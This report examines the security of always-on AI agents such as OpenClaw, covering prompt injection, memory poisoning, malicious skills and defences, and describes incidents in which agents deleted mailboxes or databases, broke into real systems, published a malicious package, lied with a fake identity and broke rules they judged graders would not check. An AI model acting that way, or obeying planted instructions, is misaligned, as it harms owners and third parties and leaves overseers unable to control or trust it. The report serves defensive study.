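*Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) calls agents like OpenClaw "insecure by default" because a single loop combines untrusted input, independent action, installable extensions and privileged access to the machine. The paper dates from March, and OpenClaw 2.0 has since fixed only part of the problem. According to TechSpot's *OpenClaw 2.0 lands with an easier setup and a rebuilt browser app* (2026), the new version hides secrets from the chat and the model and offers one-time approvals that expire, but leaves sandboxing off.

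Hiding a secret from the model protects it less than keeping it in a separate vault. Without a sandbox, an OpenClaw command can open any file that its owner's account can open, which may include a file containing a key. *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the browser app stores part of the conversation unencrypted on the owner's computer. OpenClaw's developers acknowledge that when several people share a session, the settings for who may read or take part are not a security boundary. Two related projects, NanoClaw and Nvidia's NemoClaw, run the agent in an isolated environment by default.

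### SafeHarness: checks that affect each other

In most products the checks work separately. If an input filter finds a suspicious email, the payment limit stays where it was. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAFEHARNESS*, built a harness in which a warning from one check makes the others stricter. It has four layers:

- **Inform** filters text before the model reads it. It strips hidden characters, searches for known attack phrases and has a second model remove suspicious commands. It also labels each piece of text with its source and a level of trust.
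- **Verify** judges each tool call. Fixed rules settle the clear cases and a second model examines the rest. If that model is unsure, it considers whether the call more likely came from the user's request or from an attack.
- **Constrain** sorts tools into five levels of risk, from reading to destruction. Each tool needs a token that expires after a set time and a set number of uses. A digital signature reveals whether someone has altered the tool's description.
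- **Correct** saves the state of the files and memory at intervals. If Verify diagnoses an attack, it restores the last saved state and bans the riskiest level of tools.

After further attacks, the harness removes the agent's network tools, then its ability to run programs, and finally everything except reading. After a run of safe actions, about five by default, it restores one level of access. If more than 30% of the last 20 actions were violations, the harness also sends every later call to the second model, even if the fixed rules would have allowed it.

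Restoring a saved state repairs the agent's own files and memory, but it can't reverse a sent email or a payment. The only protection against the fake premium is therefore to stop the call before it runs.

Lin and colleagues tested the design on 200 tasks from a safety benchmark, both without attacks and under five kinds of attack. They ran DeepSeek-V3.2 in three kinds of harness: a simple loop, a pair of agents in which one criticises the other's actions, and an agent that saves skills to memory as it works. The table shows results for the model without extended reasoning, and compares SafeHarness against two alternatives, no protection and a plain safety policy in the prompt. The last column counts attacked tasks that the agent both completed and handled safely.

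| Harness | Protection | Unsafe behaviour | Successful attacks | Completed safely under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple loop | None | 51.2% | 49.2% | 45.6% |
| | Safety prompt | 40.7% | 38.7% | 55.7% |
| | SafeHarness | 28.7% | 26.4% | 67.5% |
| Agent and critic | None | 45.0% | 39.4% | 48.1% |
| | Safety prompt | 31.9% | 29.2% | 62.3% |
| | SafeHarness | 26.3% | 20.2% | 59.4% |
| Agent with saved skills | None | 62.0% | 60.9% | 33.9% |
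| | Safety prompt | 54.2% | 53.0% | 41.9% |
| | SafeHarness | 39.2% | 38.0% | 56.5% |

SafeHarness had the lowest rate of unsafe behaviour in every harness, and beat two designs that filter text or audit actions without controlling the tools. But a safety prompt of a few sentences achieved between a third and 70% of the same reduction. In the harness with an agent and a critic, the safety prompt led to slightly more tasks that were both complete and safe than SafeHarness did, because SafeHarness blocked so much that overall completion fell from 86.5% to 77.9%.

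Forged memories were among the hardest attacks to stop. The attacker inserts a false conversation history in which the user has already approved the action. Under SafeHarness, the agent with saved skills still behaved unsafely in 56% of these cases. The experiment also used only one family of models. The simple loop allowed at most five steps per task, so the experiment barely tested the features that matter most for an always-on agent, such as expiring tokens and the gradual return of privileges.

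## How attackers reach agents through what they read and remember

An always-on agent reads text from strangers all day, and anyone who can get text into an email, a web page or a document can try to steer it. In a prompt injection, the attacker plants text in material the agent reads, and the model mistakes it for an instruction. For example, an attacker could attach a floor plan to an email and use white type on the plan to ask any AI reading it for the owner's tax return. The owner wouldn't see the request, but the model would read it.

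### Why models confuse data with instructions

Databases once had a similar weakness, called SQL injection. A visitor could type a database command into a web form's name field, and the database would run it. Programmers solved this by sending the program's command and the visitor's text separately, so the database never treats the text as a command.

Language models have no equivalent fix, according to David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025. The harness joins the owner's request, the instruction files and the stranger's email into one sequence of tokens. The model predicts what comes next and has no separate channel for commands. Developers can make attacks harder by labeling outside text as data and training the model to give it less authority. But the label is just more text, so David C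 thinks prompt injection may never be fully preventable. He also warns against filters that search for known attack phrases, because an attacker can reword an attack in endless ways.

Better models have made successful attacks much rarer. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 models. They succeeded 8,648 times, including at least once against every model. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on several families of models, so attackers can reuse much of their work. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that its Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a prompt-injection benchmark from Gray Swan, a company that runs such competitions.

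A model's resistance to attack also depends on what it is doing. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attack attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Safeguards lowered the 200-attempt figure to 57.1%.

A low attack success rate protects a single owner better than it protects owners as a group. If an attack works once in a thousand tries, an attacker who emails 100,000 agents can expect about 100 of them to comply.

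### The lethal trifecta

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) gives owners a rule that doesn't depend on the model resisting malicious instructions. An agent is dangerous if it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. An attacker can use the untrusted content to instruct the agent to fetch the private data and send it out. The theft fails if the agent lacks any one of the three.

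A mailbox alone provides all three, since it holds private letters, accepts messages from strangers and can send replies. Blocking email may not be enough, because an agent that loads an image from an attacker's website can include stolen data in the web address it requests. Willison is suspicious of products that promise to catch 95% of attacks, which he considers a failing grade in web security.

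The owner of the office could let the agent read the broker's emails and the lease but require approval before it sends anything. This is less convenient, because the form isn't finished until the owner looks at it. It also prevents only theft, so an agent that can't send data can still delete a folder if a stranger persuades it to by email.

David C passes on a broader rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. While a model processes someone's text, it should have only that person's privileges. A stranger has no right to delete the owner's files, so an agent shouldn't be able to delete them while reading a stranger's email.

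Memory makes this rule harder to apply. Suppose the agent reads a malicious email on Monday, when it has permission only to take notes, and copies the attacker's instruction into them. On Thursday it loads those notes while working for the owner, with the owner's full permissions. The attack works even though the harness followed the rule on both days.

### Instructions that wait in memory

*When Malicious Instructions Persist* (Huang, Zhang and Jia, 2026) tested this kind of memory poisoning in OpenClaw and Claude Code, using DeepSeek and Qwen models. In the first session, a user gave the agent a document and asked a quiz question about it. The document also contained a request to remember a rule, such as adding the attacker's account to every new calendar event. In a later session, the user asked the agent to create an ordinary calendar event. If the agent followed the rule, the attacker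 received the event's details.

The agents saved the rule in 73.7% of trials in OpenClaw and 66.9% in Claude Code. In later sessions, the rule caused a leak 55.5% of the time in OpenClaw and 81.7% in Claude Code. These sessions must have started with the rule already in memory, because the leak rate in Claude Code is higher than the saving rate. Multiplying the two rates, the full attack would succeed about 41% of the time in OpenClaw and 55% in Claude Code. The agents also answered more than 80% of the quiz questions correctly, so the user had little reason to suspect the document.

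An attack that fails at first can still work later. In Claude Code with Qwen3-Max, the document caused a leak in the first session of only 6.4% of trials, but the stored rule caused a leak in 70% of later sessions. Part of the difference may come from the tasks, since a rule about calendars has little bearing on a quiz question. But a security test that ended with the first session would have missed most of the risk.

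Marking where content came from is an obvious defence, and the experiment offers some indirect evidence that it helps. OpenClaw saved the rule from 99.4% of plain-text documents, compared with 67.2% of PDFs and 54.5% of images. Huang and colleagues suggest that this is because PDFs and images reach the model through a tool, so their content is more likely to be marked as untrusted. The agents answered the quiz questions nearly as well from PDFs and images as from text, so the marking, if that was the cause, barely reduced their ability to use the content. But more than half of the attacks in PDFs and images still got through, and some of the difference could come from the tools misreading the files.

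When an agent copies text into its notes, it also has to copy the mark showing where the text came from. If it writes "add this account to meetings" and leaves out that the rule came from a stranger's document, it can't tell in a later session that the rule wasn't its owner's. Huang and colleagues also tried putting a warning in the prompt, which reduced the saving of such rules in many settings but gave little protection once a rule was in memory.

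### False information without any instruction

An attacker can also poison memory with ordinary false claims. Suppose an email that appears to come from a colleague recommends a specific version of a program. The agent reads it during a heartbeat, and the owner never sees it. Days later, the owner asks the agent to install the program, and the agent picks that version. A filter that looks for commands would have missed the email because it contained none.

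Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Your HEARTBEAT!*, tested whether this happens in OpenClaw, where heartbeats by default share a session with the owner's conversation. They built MissClaw, a private copy of the agents' social network Moltbook, to keep the nine false posts they wrote away from real agents. Three posts recommended software versions with known security flaws, three praised the riskier of two invented financial products, and three cited academic papers that don't exist. The five test agents all ran Claude Haiku 4.5 and differed only in persona, such as "bold" or "skeptical".

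In the first experiment, an agent read a post during a heartbeat and then immediately got a related question from its user. The posts varied in whether they came from a moderator and whether the comments under them all agreed. Agreement had the larger effect, which favours attackers because they can open several accounts more easily than they can become moderators. When a post came from a moderator and the comments all agreed, it misled the bold agent in 61% of tests, the highest rate reported for this experiment. The average for the five agents was 47%, and the skeptical agent's rate was 17%.

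Letting the agents search the web while they answered reduced the average only to 44%. Some agents didn't search, and others searched but still believed the post.

The second experiment tested whether the false claim would outlast the session. After the heartbeat and some unrelated tasks, the user asked the agent to save what it had learned. The researchers then started a new session and asked a question that didn't mention the post. In the third experiment, the false post appeared in a feed with 19 harmless ones. The table shows how often, in runs without web search, the agent saved the false claim and how often it later acted on it.

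| User's request to save | Saved, single post | Misled later, single post | Saved, one post in 20 | Misled later, one post in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Casual hint | 27% | 18% | 9% | 4% |
| Polite request | 40% | 24% | 18% | 11% |
| Direct instruction | 64% | 42% | 13% | 7% |
| Instruction to review the whole session | 91% | 76% | 29% | 18% |

The paper's highest figures, 91% saved and 76% misled, therefore occurred only with both the strongest request and a heartbeat that sent the agent straight to the false post. In the more realistic feed, the same request led to 29% saved and 18% misled. Web search helped more in a new session than in the old one, cutting the misled figure from 76% to 42% when the agent was sent straight to the post and from 18% to 11% in the more realistic feed.

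No agent saved a false claim without being asked. But OpenClaw can also have a model choose what to save before it compacts a conversation, so a busy agent might save one unprompted. Each figure in the table comes from only 45 tests, with five agents and nine posts. Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and it also judged whether the agents had been misled, though the researchers checked a sample by hand.

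The experiments used the January 24, 2026 version of OpenClaw. A developer proposed a fix on February 16, and a later update included it. The fix removes a heartbeat from the session's record if the agent found nothing to report. This solves only part of the problem, because a heartbeat that produces an alert stays in the record, along with whatever the agent read.

Zhang and colleagues suggest running heartbeats in a separate session, recording the source of each memory and showing owners what happens in the background, but they tested none of these. A separate session should block the direct route into the owner's conversation, though it loses the continuity that a shared one provides. But if both sessions write to the same memory files, a false claim can still reach the conversation through those files.

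### What an agent does with poisoned memory

In *Your Agent, Their Asset*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) measured the damage an attacker can do after changing what an agent stores. They ran OpenClaw on a Mac Mini connected to Gmail, the payment service Stripe and local files. They used only their own accounts, with Stripe in test mode.

Attackers can target three parts of an agent's stored state: knowledge, identity and capability. Knowledge is the memory file. If an attacker adds a note that the owner regularly refunds all recent customers, the agent may treat a request for "the usual" refunds as routine. Identity covers the persona, the owner's profile and the operating rules. A false entry there could list the attacker's web address as the owner's backup location, and the agent would send login keys to it. Capability covers the installed skills. In one test, a skill for looking up internet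 addresses also ran a hidden script that deleted the agent's whole workspace.

The researchers tried to cause 12 kinds of harm, including leaked medical records, cancelled subscriptions and deleted emails. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent acted without asking for confirmation.

| What the attacker poisoned | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
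| Nothing | 10.0% | 25.0% | 36.7% | 26.7% |
| Knowledge | 44.2% | 80.8% | 83.3% | 89.2% |
| Identity | 33.1% | 63.1% | 75.4% | 85.4% |
| Capability | 55.4% | 57.7% | 71.5% | 88.5% |

Opus 4.6 was the most resistant model, but even its lowest attack success rate with poisoning was more than three times its rate without it. The models agreed to store false knowledge in 87.5% to 100% of cases.

These rates probably overstate how often an outside attacker would succeed. The researchers planted the false knowledge and identity entries by messaging the agent directly, as its owner would. An outsider would first have to get the entries into memory another way, such as through a document like the ones Huang and colleagues used.

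Wang and colleagues then tested defences with Sonnet 4.5, the most vulnerable model. The best was a security skill, loaded at the start of each session, that makes the agent work through a checklist before acting, with questions such as whether the owner intended the action and whether it is reversible. This cut successful attacks through knowledge to 17.5% and through identity to 9.2%. Adding safety principles to the agent's operating rules worked much less well, leaving the rates at 55.0% and 49.2%. A poisoned memory can apparently outweigh a written rule, but it is less effective when the agent has to examine the action itself before taking it.

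The researchers also instructed the agents not to change their own memory and identity files without the owner's approval. Averaged over the four models, this cut malicious changes from 87% to 5%. But the agents couldn't tell good changes from bad ones, so legitimate updates also fell, from 100% to about 6%. The agent can still learn if the owner approves those updates, but the owner then has to review nearly everything it tries to save, which can lead to approval fatigue. If the harness reliably tracked where each note came from, the owner could review only those from outside.

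### Malicious skills in public marketplaces

The checklist barely helped against poisoned skills, which still succeeded in 63.8% of tests. A skill can include a script, and the computer runs the script whether or not the model has read it. When Wang and colleagues put the malicious instruction in a skill's written description, Opus 4.6 followed it in only 3.3% of tests, but the attack succeeded every time when they hid the instruction in a script. GPT-5.4 resisted script attacks best because it sometimes read the scripts and refused to run them, but 77.1% of the attacks still worked.

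Owners can easily come across such skills. Wang and colleagues cite research by two security companies. Koi Security found 341 malicious skills on ClawHub, and Snyk counted 1,467 malicious payloads. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) cites a third figure, from Cisco, that 26% of about 31,000 public skills had at least one vulnerability. A vulnerability is a weakness that someone could exploit, and most of the people who wrote those skills probably meant no harm. Koi's 341 would be less than 1% of ClawHub's 40,000 or so entries, but a single malicious skill can do a lot of damage if it becomes popular.

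A digital signature can protect against some of this. The publisher signs the skill, and the harness checks the signature before installing or updating it. The check fails if someone has changed the files since the publisher signed them. A signature also shows which publisher's key signed the skill, so an owner can choose to install skills only from publishers they trust. It doesn't show that the skill is safe, since an attacker can sign a malicious skill too. Wang and colleagues recommend signing, along with sandboxes and monitoring, but didn't test any of these defenses. An owner who accepts only a few known publishers gives up most of the marketplace. A sandbox works on skills from any publisher because it limits which files a script can reach and delete.

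### The same model in different harnesses

How well a model resists attacks depends heavily on the harness around it. *HarnessRisk* (Bai, Duan and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 128 office and technical tasks, each with a malicious instruction hidden in something the agent had to read. The tasks covered every stage of running an agent, from setting it up and installing extensions to cleaning up after an attack. The table shows the attack success rates for the four models that ran in all three harnesses.

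| Model | OpenClaw | Hermes Agent | Nanobot |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 54.7% | 23.8% | 12.6% |
| MiniMax M3 | 31.2% | 14.8% | 26.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0% | 65.4% | 37.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 80.9% | 65.6% | 55.2% |

GLM-5.2 was more than four times as vulnerable in OpenClaw as in Nanobot. In one task, it gave away new login credentials in OpenClaw but refused the same request in Nanobot. No harness was safest for every model, and DeepSeek did worse in Hermes Agent than in OpenClaw. Bai and colleagues think the harnesses differ in how they present the source of a text and what the owner has authorised.

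The agents often noticed the attack and carried it out anyway. MiniMax M3 in OpenClaw identified a specific risk in 97.9% of runs, yet 31.2% of the attacks succeeded. In the clean-up tasks, some agents recognised contamination but left the unsafe skill or access token in place. Checking whether the agent completed the user's task wouldn't reveal the problem, because in 59% of OpenClaw runs the agent completed the task and also did something unsafe.

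Bai and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.7 only in OpenClaw, where 47.7% of the attacks succeeded. On the benchmark that Anthropic cites, about 0.1% of single attempts did. The difference probably comes mostly from the tasks. Attacks in *HarnessRisk* worked best while the agent was setting up its own harness, when it might be following a guide that tells it to change security settings. Such a guide is supposed to contain instructions, so a malicious one is hard to spot. The researchers also used a March version of OpenClaw. A language model graded the runs, and in about 90% of a sample it agreed with fixed checks on whether the attack had succeeded.

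*HarnessSafe* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2026) focuses on attacks that pass through stored state, with 328 cases involving memory, skills, tools, summaries and shared files. It scores each run by how far the attack got, from 100 if the agent never touched the poisoned material to 0 if the whole attack succeeded. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 62.3 in OpenAI's Codex, where 4.0% of attacks succeeded, and 39.4 in Claude Code, where 16.9% did.

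The model mattered at least as much. In Claude Code, attacks succeeded 1.3% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 54.3% of the time against MiniMax M2.5. Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol had the best overall score but the lowest score on poisoned skills of the seven main combinations, so an owner who uses many skills might choose differently from one who relies on memory. The researchers ran each case only once. They also gave the agents the loosest permissions available, so an owner with stricter settings should see fewer successful attacks.

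The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a three-week Gray Swan contest with large prizes for prompt injections that work against production harnesses.

*HarnessSafe* also shows that a stored attack can still be stopped after it has been planted. In 279 cases with Claude Haiku 4.5, 25.8% of attacks succeeded, but only 1.8% did when the researchers cleaned the poisoned memory or file before the agent used it again. The researchers knew exactly what to clean, whereas an owner would first have to find the poisoned note among months of legitimate ones.

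### Defences that learn from failed attacks

Hand-written defences have had limited success against poisoned memory and skills. Ruan and colleagues compared three existing OpenClaw add-ons with their own system, HARD, using an agent that ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. HARD has two defences, a written security policy that the agent's model reads and a set of rules that can block the agent's actions. It collects runs in which an attack succeeded or the agent failed its task, and a language model works out which defence was at fault and rewrites it.

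| Defence | Attacks through memory | User's task completed | Attacks through skills | User's task completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.9% | 57.8% | 60.5% | 49.3% |
| SecureClaw | 57.3% | 56.4% | 46.9% | 56.5% |
| ClawKeeper | 53.9% | 58.6% | 54.3% | 52.0% |
| OpenClaw Shield | 36.5% | 69.2% | 39.5% | 62.8% |
| HARD | 13.9% | 85.9% | 7.4% | 95.1% |

The completion figures are for tasks under attack. HARD improved them because an agent that ignores the attacker can continue its task. With HARD, agents completed 95.0% of harmless tasks in the memory test and 91.0% in the skill test, compared with 88.1% and 95.7% without a defence. These differences could be due to chance. The paper's text gives slightly different attack rates for HARD, 6.7% for memory and 10.2% for skills, but these are also far lower than the rates for the add-ons.

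HARD was developed using the same types of attack as in the test, though on different tasks. Ruan and colleagues also tested attackers who adapted to the defence, but only with malicious requests sent directly to the agent. When the attacker kept refining the request, 26.5% of attacks succeeded against HARD, only slightly fewer than the 30.1% against the best add-on. An attacker who adapts a poisoned memory or skill to get past HARD might also succeed more often than the table suggests.

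The results also depend on which model rewrites the defences. When GPT-5.5 rewrote them, HARD cut the success rate of memory attacks to 20.3%, but the agent completed only 7.2% of its users' tasks under attack, compared with 57.8% with no defence.

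## How agents exceed their instructions without an attacker

An agent can exceed its instructions even when nobody is attacking it. Suppose the office owner asked to see the insurance form before it went to the broker, and the agent sent it anyway. The mistake could have any of four causes, each with its own remedy.

| Cause | Why the agent sends the form | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Lost instruction | The owner's request has dropped out of its context | A rule stored outside the conversation |
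| Unclear authority | The owner said "deal with the broker", which may or may not include sending | A stated limit, or a question to the owner |
| Wrong belief about its surroundings | It takes the broker's address for a test account | Clear information about which systems are real |
| Pursuit past a known limit | It has the request in view, but the deadline is close | A block that the model can't override, or better training |

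One incident can have several causes, and outsiders often know only what the agent did and what its owner thinks happened.

### A lost instruction

In February 2026, Summer Yue, Meta's director of alignment (the work of making AI systems do what people intend), connected an OpenClaw agent to her main mailbox. She asked it to suggest emails to archive or delete, and added, "don't action until I tell you to." The agent started deleting emails in bulk and continued after she wrote "Do not do that" and "STOP OPENCLAW" from her phone, so she ran to her Mac mini to stop it. Willison reproduces her posts and screenshots. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), a machine-written summary, reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records only that the agent reportedly tried to delete her emails.

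Yue blamed compaction. The same request had worked on a small test mailbox, but her real one was big enough to trigger a summary, and she said the summary lost her instruction. This is plausible, since compaction is known to drop instructions, but CoClaw, an anonymous site about OpenClaw, notes that the public documents don't independently confirm it. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that Yue also had some doubts, because she had earlier deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files and didn't know whether she had missed one.

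The agent later admitted breaking her instruction and apologised, according to Particle.news' *Meta AI Safety Director Says OpenClaw Agent Deleted Hundreds of Emails*. This doesn't show that the agent had the instruction all along, because it could equally have found the instruction again in the session's history or just agreed with an angry owner.

Compaction is also a poor explanation for the ignored stop messages, because they were new. OpenClaw can hold a new message until the current run ends, so the model may not have received them in time. If so, either a better summary or a stop button that worked outside the conversation would have saved the emails.

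### Unclear authority

Jack Luo, a computer science student, set up an OpenClaw agent to explore what it could do and told it to connect to platforms for agents, such as Moltbook. In February 2026 he said he had discovered that the agent had created a profile for him on MoltMatch, an experimental dating site, and was screening possible matches. He hadn't asked it to do this, and he said the profile didn't reflect him. His broad instruction arguably covered a dating site built for agents, so the most likely cause is that the limits of the agent's authority were unclear, though the evidence is mainly his own account.

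The same month, an OpenClaw agent offered a code change to Matplotlib, a free library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain it, rejected the change because the project wanted a human contributor. The agent then published a blog post attacking his motives. Shambaugh later reported that the agent's anonymous operator had come forward and denied ordering the post. But the operator had given the agent a persona file that encouraged strong opinions and told it not to back down. Those instructions may have led the agent to treat a public attack as part of its role. The cause is less certain than in Luo's case, because the only evidence against a direct order is the operator's denial.

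Much better evidence comes from a set of accidents at Anthropic, because its researchers had the complete records and could replay them. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident among runs that the first search had missed, and disclosed it in a longer assessment that September. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts then found no others as serious.

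All four happened in "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and find hidden information. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration at the outside partner that built the exercises had left the internet open. The prompts also didn't list which systems the models were allowed to attack.

| Model | What it took the real systems for | How the incident ended |
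|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company taking part in the exercise | The company's system stopped responding |
| Internal research model | Machines in a simulated copy of the internet | The model recognised a real company and stopped |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Parts of a simulation | The session timed out |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Machines set up for the exercise | The model ran out of tokens |

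The clearest case of unclear authority involved Opus 4.7, which couldn't find the flag on its assigned target and then came across a real company with almost the same name. It recognised that the company was real but assumed that anything it could reach was part of the exercise. It downloaded user records and deleted an account.

Anthropic tested this explanation by restarting the model partway through the record with small changes to the text it was given. With no changes, Opus 4.7 accessed the company's system in 69% of replays. Adding further proof that the business was real made almost no difference (67%). A notice on the company's system forbidding access cut the rate to 23%, and nearly all of that access was only reading. A firmer note from the operator cut the access rate to zero. So the model's behaviour depended on what it took to be permitted.

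Without prompting, the agent considered who owned the system or had authorised the attack in only 1.5% of replays. When the researchers asked whether it had permission, it answered yes 75% of the time. When they then asked who had given that permission, it said every time that its actions weren't permitted. A harness could ask an agent who gave it permission before any action on an unfamiliar system.

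### A wrong belief about the surroundings

The exercise automatically shut down the internal research model's target machine after 24 hours. While looking for the machine, the model reached the internet and used about 50,000 tokens reasoning about whether what it had found was real. It concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the entire internet.

Some of the clues did suggest that the system wasn't real, such as suspiciously fast replies. But the model also explained away good evidence that it was real, including genuine security certificates. When Anthropic showed the same clues one at a time to a fresh copy of the model, the copy read 66% of them as signs of a real system, compared with only 31% for the model during the incident.

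The model's wrong belief clearly affected its behaviour here. The researchers replayed the run with a sentence inserted into the model's reasoning. The model backed off in every replay where the sentence described its surroundings as real, and in none where they were described as simulated. In the original run, the model eventually recognised a company's name and stopped by itself, and Anthropic's July account described this as a hopeful sign about newer models. But in the September replays from the same moment, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so its stopping in the original run may have been luck.

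The model also had no approved way to give up. Anthropic replayed the run with a command for ending an impossible task, and in every replay the model used it within four turns of losing its target. The early version of Opus 4.6 had such a command and tried it as soon as its task became impossible, but a fault in the harness stopped the command from working. The model tried to give up seven more times before the session ended. An agent working overnight needs a way to report that it can't do a job, and the operator needs to test that the reporting works.

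Mythos 5 published a malicious software package to PyPI, the public repository where most Python software comes from. Fifteen outside systems installed it in the hour before PyPI took it down. The model then used a security company's leaked credentials to enter the company's database.

Early on, Mythos 5 had written that publishing to the real PyPI would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution." It later dismissed this concern, treating the systems' 2026 date as proof that they were staged. When security scanners installed its package, it assumed they were scripted. Fresh copies of Mythos 5 that saw each piece of evidence in the record separately judged 79% of it to be from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly described its surroundings as real in only about 1% of its actions.

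Stronger evidence that the target was real changed what Mythos 5 wrote but not how often it went ahead. When this evidence was added just before the model committed to its plan, the share of replays in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. It still went ahead in about 45% of replays, the same as before. Only an explicit statement that it was dealing with the public internet stopped it from publishing the package by its original route, and even then it looked for a simulated way to publish it in 22% of replays. A mistaken belief that the target wasn't real therefore explains only part of the model's behavior.

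A reminder of the rules worked better when it was recent. The model stopped 90% of the time when the latest message restricted it to the systems named in its task, but only 40% of the time when three turns of its own work followed that message. An instruction can apparently become much less effective while it is still in the context window, which is another reason not to assume that compaction alone explains what happened to Yue's mailbox. These replays began in the middle of an attack, so an agent doing ordinary office work may keep to its limits for longer. Still, a harness could easily repeat the relevant limit just before a risky action.

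In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models wrote that they were in a simulation. In September it withdrew that judgement and said it had relied too much on the models' statements. It now identifies two faults in the models, biased reasoning and recklessness, and defines recklessness as a willingness to keep trying to solve a task even when this could cause harm. It also found that no model had pursued a goal beyond its exercise, worked with other agents or tried to hide what it had done.

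Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 27% of its answers when the researchers described the question as a private note, compared with 13% otherwise, which slightly complicates the finding about concealment. Anthropic was also judging its own models, though METR has agreed to investigate independently with access to the transcripts and staff.

Other companies had similar accidents. CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) reports that Meta confirmed one, and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026) reports that Google did too. Misconfigured tests can evidently lead models from several companies into real systems.

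### Pursuit past a known limit

The best-known example outside a laboratory happened in July 2025. Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software founders, was building an application with an agent from the coding company Replit. He had ordered a freeze on changes, but the agent deleted his live database. It then incorrectly told him that he couldn't restore the data.

The agent repeated the freeze order afterwards and said it had panicked. A model's explanation of an earlier action is just more generated text, so this apparent admission that it knew the limit doesn't establish whether the order was influencing the model when it deleted the data. The order could also have lost its influence by then, as in the Mythos 5 replays. Replit responded by separating development databases from live ones, which protects the live data whatever the cause.

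Training records give better evidence, because they include the reasoning a model wrote before it acted. Anthropic used a classifier to find training episodes in which a model recognised a constraint, gave a reason for ignoring it and then broke it. These made up about 2% to 3% of episodes late in the training of five recent models. In the most common type, the model reasoned that the tests wouldn't check for the violation. In one example, Mythos 5 noted that restarting a program was technically against the rules, but decided that only the final file would affect its grade.

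Before the incidents came to light, Anthropic had also reported that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions for a user's benefit, and that analyses of the model's internal activity suggested it was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. This is weaker evidence than the written reasoning, because methods for reading a model's internal activity are still unreliable.

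In July 2026, Mythos 5 acted without authorisation in 9 of 43 tests run by the British government's AI Security Institute, according to Radar Digital's *Mythos 5 acted without authorization in 9 of 43 AISI tests* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so no misconfiguration was involved. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) reports that the model spent 34 hours trying to get malicious code into a real project. When someone challenged it, it used a fake second identity and rewrote the record of its changes.

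Anthropic later judged that this behaviour involved severe overreach and dishonesty (Arghire, 2026, *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*). The lack of concealment in the other four incidents therefore doesn't show that the model is generally open about what it does. It is less clear whether Mythos 5 knew it was overstepping. When Anthropic simulated such situations, Mythos 5 took some of its harmful actions after concluding that the computers were real but the people were bots. If it believed the same during the real incident, it might not have thought its lies were deceiving anyone.

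### How often current models overstep

Anthropic has since used simulations to measure how often its models overstep their limits. In the first test below, the model gets a hacking exercise that it can solve only by going outside the permitted systems. In the second, it gets an ordinary software or data job that it can't finish without probing its sandbox or breaking out of it.

| Model | Took a severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Tried to leave the sandbox |
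|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

These rates are probably higher than in normal use, because every task is impossible and an automated tester tries to provoke bad behaviour. The comparison between models is more useful. Mythos 5 was far worse than the others in the hacking exercise, and the two newest models rarely or never tried to leave the sandbox. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the model most likely to try to leave, but the older Sonnet 4.6 has a higher rate in Anthropic's own figures.

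The latest models also do well in a separate test with a deliberately weakened sandbox. According to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026), Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios and Opus 5.5 did so in 3.3%, a difference too small to matter. Mythos 5 did so in 39%.

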